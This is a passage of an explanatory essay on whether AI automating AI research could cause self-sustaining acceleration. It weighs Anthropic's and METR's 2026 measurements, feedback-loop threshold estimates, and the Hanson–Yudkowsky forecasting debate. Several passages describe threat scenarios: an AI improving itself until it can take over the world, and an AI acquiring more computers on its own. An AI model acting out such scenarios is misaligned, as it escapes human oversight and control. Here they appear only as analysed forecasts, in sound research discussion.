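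They also describe how very intelligent machines could get round this by greatly speeding up innovation in physical work. Engineers could replace some trials with simulations and run others side by side. That would not help with a drug whose benefits take five years to appear, because testing a thousand such drugs at once still takes five years. Developers can improve AI software without most physical trials until it needs more chips.

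Regulation and slow adoption can cause delays even when the technology works. In Jones's slides, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. An AI company can use its own systems in research without waiting for customers, so slow adoption would delay the wider economic effects more than the research. But it would also leave the company with less money for chips. A government can make a legal waiting period as long as it likes, though whether the rule holds back research worldwide depends on whether other countries adopt it too.

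Aghion and colleagues also describe a problem with incentives. If each invention replaced the last one almost immediately, nobody would earn enough from an invention to pay for the human work needed for the next. This would slow growth only if invention still required some human work and companies had to pay for it out of profits.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad combines several of these limits into a general argument against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence.

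He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to the claim that growth will continue through many factors of ten, but it has less force against the claim that AI could fit ten years of progress into one.

He also argues that ideas would get harder to find for machines, as they do for people, but growth can still accelerate if λ is greater than β.

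He calculates that an algorithm can become at most ten times faster if one-tenth of it does not speed up. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". His example supports a weaker claim, because it rules out runaway growth but allows a tenfold speed-up.

He supports his argument about physical limits with the example of chips, whose smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits certainly exist, but nobody knows how far today's software is from reaching them.

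Thorstad then argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. How much this proves depends on the scale, since linear gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. But he is right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should explain what they would measure.

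Thorstad also replies to Chalmers, a defender of the hypothesis, who had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers argued that Turing's abilities differed only a little from the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, cannot show that the pattern will continue. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. Both points seriously weaken Chalmers's argument.

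Bostrom argues that intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. He assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, because Moore's Law had continued with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising, which would rule out even exponential growth.

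The objection is correct that each doubling takes more effort, but its conclusion does not follow for chips, because each doubling also adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Between 1971 and 2014 chips improved about two-millionfold while the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, so the effort for each extra transistor fell roughly 100,000-fold. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula would still give explosive growth, with an exponent of about 1.8 instead of his 2. But growth would slow if each doubling of transistors added only one more point of intelligence, since every point would take more effort than the last. Thorstad's answer to Bostrom therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

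## AI systems doing AI research

By late 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how they used their own systems in research, and one had let outsiders examine its records. The figures concern three different things: how much of the work AI does, how much faster progress has become, and whether each gain leads to a large enough further gain to keep progress accelerating. AI could do nine-tenths of a company's research without speeding it up if staff spent all the time they saved checking the results. A feedback loop could also double the company's pace and still be too weak to sustain itself.

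Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and much of it is self-reported. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the latest figures came out, so it had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

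The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Writing code is also only one part of research. If coding took up 30% of a project's time and Claude made 80% of that coding instant, the project would go only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now also checks every proposed change. When tested on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

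In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built it from internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The table combines Mint's description with figures from Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
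|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use with no human involved | none |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | more than 64% |
| AL2 and below | Does less than this, or nothing | under 10% |

In February the share at AL4 had been below 1%. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A task could also move from AL3 to AL4 because people supervise it less closely, even if the model is no better at it. Still, small errors in the ratings could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

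Anthropic also counted about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, but nobody has shown how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. OpenAI's published figure also measures input. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI probably wouldn't have expanded this use so much without some benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how large that benefit was.

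### What the models can do in research

AI systems perform best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

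In one test, AI agents soon stopped making much progress on code that people had already worked hard to speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, describes the test in an appendix. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with those programmers, METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human work. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but got little further after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares such agents to apple pickers who quickly clear the low branches. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact sums mean little.

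AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in the training time of Google's language models looks like a similar case, a small saving on software that engineers had presumably already tuned. The 52-fold result and the NanoGPT result are compatible because models can improve neglected code enormously, but engineers at an AI company have usually tuned its most valuable code already.

Agents have also run a whole project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Anthropic measured success as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen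 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

It is harder to tell whether AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

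The researchers had made mistakes at all 129 moments, so the comparison favors the models. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that took over every decision would fix some mistakes but also replace some good steps with worse ones. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than the 64% figure.

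### How much faster progress has become

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October the average answer in informal Slack polls had reached 12 times, for staff using the company's best unreleased model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little thought into them and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. People can also misjudge their own speed. A controlled 2025 study by METR researchers found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

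Another way is to look at how fast the models improve. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Anthropic says that this horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. That makes the doubling 1.75 times as fast, but the measure doesn't show why it sped up. METR is also running out of hard enough tasks, so it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

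The best evidence so far comes from METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

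The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% range for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had already published lower estimates in the system cards for its models. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes second-hand from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

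| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |

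All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look better than it was. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most. Given the figure of 1.4, an estimate from one company's models may not hold for the whole industry.

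Thezvi points out that the evidence for a lasting speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. The scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with steady progress before and after. Adding the later unreleased models makes a lasting rise in the rate of progress more likely than a single jump. But the public cannot use those models, and METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

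METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that most progress came from people working with AI rather than from AI working alone.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could speed up other AI developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with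 many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's own surveys, but it is one team's interpretation of records that few others have seen.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

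### The core loop

Even a reliable measurement of faster progress would not show whether the acceleration can sustain itself, a question Cunningham and colleagues try to answer with existing data. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement" because people use the latter in so many ways. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity at a finite date, a stricter sense than Good's.

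They also distinguish between the work AI could do and the work it actually does. AI research becomes automatable when AI can make improvements as good as human researchers do at the same cost. A company might still employ human researchers after that point, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

Their core loop has three links:

1. Research improves *algorithmic efficiency*, so that training a model to a given standard takes less computing power.
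2. Better algorithms make AI models more capable.
3. More capable models make research more productive, which improves the algorithms again.

To illustrate the first link, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

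return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation. Applying that equation to AI researchers meant assuming that doubling efficiency simply doubles the number of researchers, so the other two terms multiplied to 1. Here their product can differ from 1, because a better model may do more or less research than an extra copy of the old one.

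### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term, the return to research, by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They put both at threefold a year. They base the figure for effort on the leading companies' staff, which has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Because the two rates are equal, their estimate of the return is 1.

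For the last term, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used to train them. Scores rise by about 0.065 points with each 1% increase in computing power, and by about 4.5 points with each doubling. They assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect as 1% more computing power.

The threshold follows from these two numbers. The index rises by 0.065 points when efficiency rises by 1%, so a whole point corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15%. With a return of 1, research effort must rise by the same percentage as efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Growth therefore speeds up only if each point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

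The actual gain per point is the hardest number to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code came out and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from using Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain in output over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

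By these figures, the acceleration was not self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and do not rule out that the loop will pass the threshold soon.

The 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows the results of putting other estimates they cite into their formula and leaving everything else the same.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
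|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers all stages of training. If it is right, the threshold falls to 7%, and the same 9% exceeds it. Like Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the method assumes steady progress. If progress at Anthropic has since doubled in speed, the ratio of the two growth rates no longer gives the return to research.

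The 9% figure is even less reliable, because it combines a survey about one model with the index score of another. Anthropic itself says the survey answers were probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the figure to between 2% and 4% per point.

People are also only one input to research. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on computing, making the staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6.

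But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first ten points raised output to 1.5 times its original level and the last six raised it to 4 times that original level. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six would have added more than 15% on average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

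METR's later polls are a reason to measure again, but they are not evidence that the loop has passed the threshold. In October, staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those answers were accurate and measured total research effort, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5. But the answers are probably not accurate, and staff output is not the same as total research effort.

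### Fast progress from a weak loop

METR's doubling and the 9% estimate do not contradict each other. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to nearly 0.6% more research effort, and in time to nearly 0.6% more efficiency. That gain leads to a smaller one, and so on. As with the neutrons in Fermi's pile, the total is

1 / (1 − 0.585) ≈ 2.4.

A loop of this strength could eventually make algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast as they would without it, while still depending entirely on growth in staff and computing power. If those stopped growing, progress would slow again.

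Doubling the index's pace would be a large change. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds about 10 points a year on the slope above, and a threefold gain in efficiency adds another 7. If the total rose 1.9 times as fast and computing power contributed the same amount, better algorithms and data would have to add about 22 points a year instead of 7, roughly three times their previous pace.

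This is only a rough guide, because it applies industry-wide averages to one company and assumes that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's. But it narrows the gap between METR's doubling and the 12-fold gains that staff reported. Speeding up three-quarters of the research 12-fold and the rest not at all would make the research as a whole about three times as fast.

The growth of a score also depends on its scale, as with Elo points in chess. If the benchmarks in the upper part of the index are easier to improve on, progress will look faster there. The test for self-sustaining acceleration avoids this problem in principle, because a different scale would change the 15% and the 9% by the same factor and so would not change which is larger.

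Burtsev recommends tracking a loop over several generations of models to see how much each gain helps the next and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Some of that help is lost because results fail tests or wait for review, and he calls the fraction that remains *operational closure*. The share of work that AI leads is a weak guide to the strength of the loop, because closure can be high at a company with many human reviewers if they work quickly, and low at a fully automated company if its results are poor.

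He also shows that the time between models limits how fast even a strong enough loop can grow. If each gain returns 20% larger in the next model, and a new model takes six months, a gain takes almost four generations, or about 23 months, to double, however fast the research itself becomes.

### Acceleration that stops or stays narrow

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that later dies out a *growth spurt*. AI might cause one by speeding up only the parts of training that are easy to test, until the slow parts use most of the computing power. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

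Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

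Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues indicates that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this pattern is inherent in algorithms, automated research with fixed computing power would soon stall. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept building larger computers. AI systems doing research with fixed computing power would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small computers.

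Acceleration could also stay within a few fields. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research, such as optimising code, and these are unusually easy to practise and check. Other abilities might improve more slowly because they depend on scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than general acceleration. Narrow acceleration might bring rapid advances in software, mathematics and computational chemistry while messier work changed slowly. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn efficiently in new settings, and the gains would then spread to other fields.

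Several of these limits depend on money and politics as well as technology. AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

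Better data could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. Yudkowsky asked a similar question about giving Intel's engineers computers from a different year, but a company could run this trial by giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were five index points apart, the teams with the newer one would have to do roughly twice as much research as the others for the loop to sustain itself.

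## Forecasting from past growth or from the mechanism

METR found about a year of faster progress at one company, which is far too little to extrapolate over decades by itself. Some forecasters therefore look at how often comparable changes have happened before. Others model how AI research works and calculate where its feedback would lead. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and among people who argue about AI today, comes from which method they trust.

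### Three transitions as a guide

Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past events that suit its forecast and refuses to discuss any others. He thought Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson replied that he knew of no law that made such events share the same causes or arrive on schedule. He uses the last three transitions, to humans, farming and industry, as a "useful if weak" prior, a starting estimate that better evidence can revise. From them he tentatively infers that sudden, lasting rises in growth are very rare, that the gains have spread more equally each time, and that the main cause was better ways of sharing innovations.

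Hanson therefore doubts Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a cheap machine in somebody's basement improves itself over a weekend until it can take over the world. He argues that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has jumped only three times. In his view, an AI that can change its own design would be one more influence. He would expect a jump only if there were a specific reason to think this influence unusually powerful, and he wants that reason stated in terms that economists have already tested on real economies.

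Three cases are too few to estimate precisely how often such events occur. If they occur at random, seeing three is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95% range), so their true rate is uncertain by a factor of about 14.

The forecast depends even more on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. The growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, in the 2 million years that Hanson's figures cover. If the chance of a jump is the same every year, the chance of another in the next century is about 0.01%. But Hanson counts in doublings, and there had been about 26 of those by 2008. If the chance is the same for every doubling, and the economy keeps doubling every 19 years, the chance of another jump in the next century is about one in three. Both calculations use the same history but make different assumptions about what causes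 a jump, so even a forecast from past growth needs some theory of the mechanism.

### Curves that hold only while people do the research

Psychologists call Hanson's approach the *outside view*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of people predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping. They predict more accurately if they remember when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail.

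He counters this with the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a pattern called the Phillips curve. The data came from years when the American central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that a forecaster should model the behaviour that produces a curve, because the curve may no longer hold if that behaviour changes.

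Yudkowsky thinks growth curves have the same weakness, because they record what human researchers achieved at human speed. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's Law stayed on the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips would get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thought it physically possible for a machine to think a million times faster than a person. Such a machine would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that the next generation of chips would still take 18 months.

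But trends can persist because people work to preserve them. Chip makers raised their research effort eighteen-fold to keep Moore's Law on schedule, and Yudkowsky grants that Intel may have matched its research spending to what the industry expected. An industry with far more productive researchers might use part of the gain to cut research budgets instead of speeding up progress.

Fermi's reactor is a clear case in which understanding the mechanism worked better than extending the trend. Someone who saw only the chart would have expected the radiation to level off as before, but Fermi announced that this time it would keep climbing. He also knew that about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from fragments that take a while to break down. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, k (the average number of new fissions each fission causes) was 0.9946. The reaction could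 keep going only with the late ones, so the radiation took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium. He hopes only to tell three broad outcomes apart:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one would, because the easy discoveries have gone, and life continues much as before.
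- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over the world's mental work, and growth rises smoothly to a much higher rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 even without slow steps such as building chip factories. An AI improves its own software or gets hold of more computers, and is far more capable before any new factory opens.

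The Lucas critique isn't enough to decide whether to forecast from past growth or from the mechanism. It gives a reason to think an old curve may fail, but no way to work out the new one, and there is no record against which to check a model of a mechanism nobody has tried.

Hanson's demand for tested concepts has since become easier to meet. Jones's equation comes from ordinary growth economics, and replacing a fixed human staff with AI researchers adds λ to its growth exponent. Under standard theory, this influence is therefore unusually powerful, though the exponent may or may not end up above 1. Hanson also limited his advice to the period "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". METR's findings at Anthropic are early evidence of some self-growth, though people still do much of the work.

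The choice of method does not settle the answer either, as forecasts from earlier sections show.

| | Growth much as before | A break |
|---|---|---|
| **Extends past growth** | The conventional forecast of 2.5% a year or less | Hanson's next growth mode; Roodman's median date of 2047 for infinite output |
| **Models the mechanism** | Bontadini and colleagues' extra percentage point a year | Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation |

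Hanson and Roodman extrapolate from past growth and forecast a break because the history they use includes accelerations. Someone whose data start in 1950 finds steady growth and forecasts more of it. Forecasts from models of the mechanism depend mostly on how fast automation proceeds and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### What happened after 2008

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reprints a passage in which Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that an AI would improve within weeks or hours, and would soon be able to make advances that would take people decades.

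Neither man's forecast fits what followed very well. Capable AI came from large neural networks that people designed and trained with huge amounts of data and computing power. No program rewrote itself within days, and several companies have produced models of similar ability within months of each other. This looks more like Hanson's world of large organisations and shared discoveries than Yudkowsky's small project in a basement. But Hanson mainly pictured an economy run by software copies of scanned human brains, and nobody has made such a copy. The world economy has not entered a new growth mode, but this isn't evidence against either man, because neither had said it would happen by now.

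In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful idea, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero (the successor to AlphaGo Zero) and the rise of deep learning had changed his views a good deal. He said he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to advance, which was also his strongest argument against Hanson, and had missed a more boring one. Running a system on 10,000 of Google's AI chips turned out to be "just a way of getting powerful capabilities without RSI".

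He did not think this refuted his argument. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond people, not how it would reach their level. He thought Hanson's case against rapid progress had failed instead, and sooner than he had expected.

Ngo answered that the argument becomes a forecast only if one adds the premise that nothing else will make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises openly. Ngo also argued that anyone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have put less trust in the self-improvement argument, even without knowing what the surprise would be.

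That is a fair criticism of forecasting from a mechanism. Yudkowsky may have been right about what self-improvement would do and still missed what came first. Hanson's method did no better here, since farming and industry gave no reason to expect so much from predicting the next word of a text. Yudkowsky's claim about AI far more capable than people has not yet been tested. The feedback that METR studied runs through a company of people and agents, which is quite unlike a program that rewrites its own source code.

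### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made one of the best-known recent cases for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve quickly. They distinguish inventing the methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products, which is slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, decades later.

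They are also cautious about research. They point out that although the number of AI papers has grown very fast, researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for many years. Automated research might produce many more results without exploring many more directions.

Their argument about adoption applies more to the economy as a whole than to the feedback inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers.

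Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly all the mental work that people do. They also agreed that such an AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree mainly about whether this will happen soon.

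Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a broader case for continuity in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said the world has long been in an intelligence explosion, because people have been automating work since the Industrial Revolution. He saw language models as a continuation of compilers, code editors and search engines, which also helped programmers write better software. He had looked for the effects of the computer and the iPhone in economic output statistics and could not find them, because the technologies spread so gradually that their effects blended into the existing exponential curve. He expected the same to happen with AI.

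Patel objected that AI might replace workers instead of only helping them, and that growth had jumped once before, at the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy suspected that this assumed a sudden leap in what AI can do, which he did not expect. But growth can speed up without a sudden leap, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy's argument is sound for the period since the late nineteenth century, but Hanson's and Roodman's longer data series are a reason to consider earlier growth too.

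Karpathy had also recently written a small language model from scratch and found AI coding tools of limited use, because the code was unlike most of their training data. He took this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon automate AI research. However, this was one programmer's experience, from four months before Anthropic's index began to climb from below 1%.

### The case for a break in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that a break is possible soon. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less, which does not require growth to become infinite.

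They accept that earlier technologies, such as chips, also fed back into their own design, but they think AI differs in how much of the work it does. As it replaces people on more tasks, each improvement in software speeds up a larger share of the research. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce would then grow another 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

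Chan and colleagues argue that the number of researchers matters because progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times as many would speed progress up by as much. When computing power or time is scarce, losing researchers can slow progress much more than adding researchers speeds it up.

Their forecast relies on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the forecast is that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill got those values by counting research papers, and their figures for OpenAI were some above 1 and some below.

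The timing also depends on where in the range the true ratio lies and how fast progress is at the start. Suppose software efficiency initially doubles every 7.6 months and λ is 1. By Jones's equation, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 21 months if the ratio is 1.9, and after nearly five years if it is 1.2.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly indirect, and they have no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. They expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain the current rate of progress. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for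 an explosion but are probably getting close.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, is more definite. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and proposed that companies slow down so that safety work could keep up. METR's study supports his claim that progress had sped up and, more tentatively, his explanation, but it does not show that the feedback could continue without more staff and computing power.

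Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to want outside checks on his claims, but it is not evidence that they are false.

### Observations that would change minds

Forecasts still differ widely. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, do research projects that take people months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a timescale of decades. Specialists were already split in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports a survey in which AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that feedback would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of those who answered, 53% gave this at least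 an even chance.

Several of the people in this debate have indicated, directly or by implication, what would count against them:

- Hanson would give more weight to new concepts if AI visibly sustained its own growth, or if established growth theory singled out self-improvement as unusually powerful.
- Yudkowsky asked in 2013 for a regular curve of increasing difficulty that rules out an explosion and still fits the history of computer chips.
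- Chan and colleagues' case would fail if the return to research turned out to be below 1. It would be much weaker if useful experiments turned out to need more computing power in proportion to the largest training runs.
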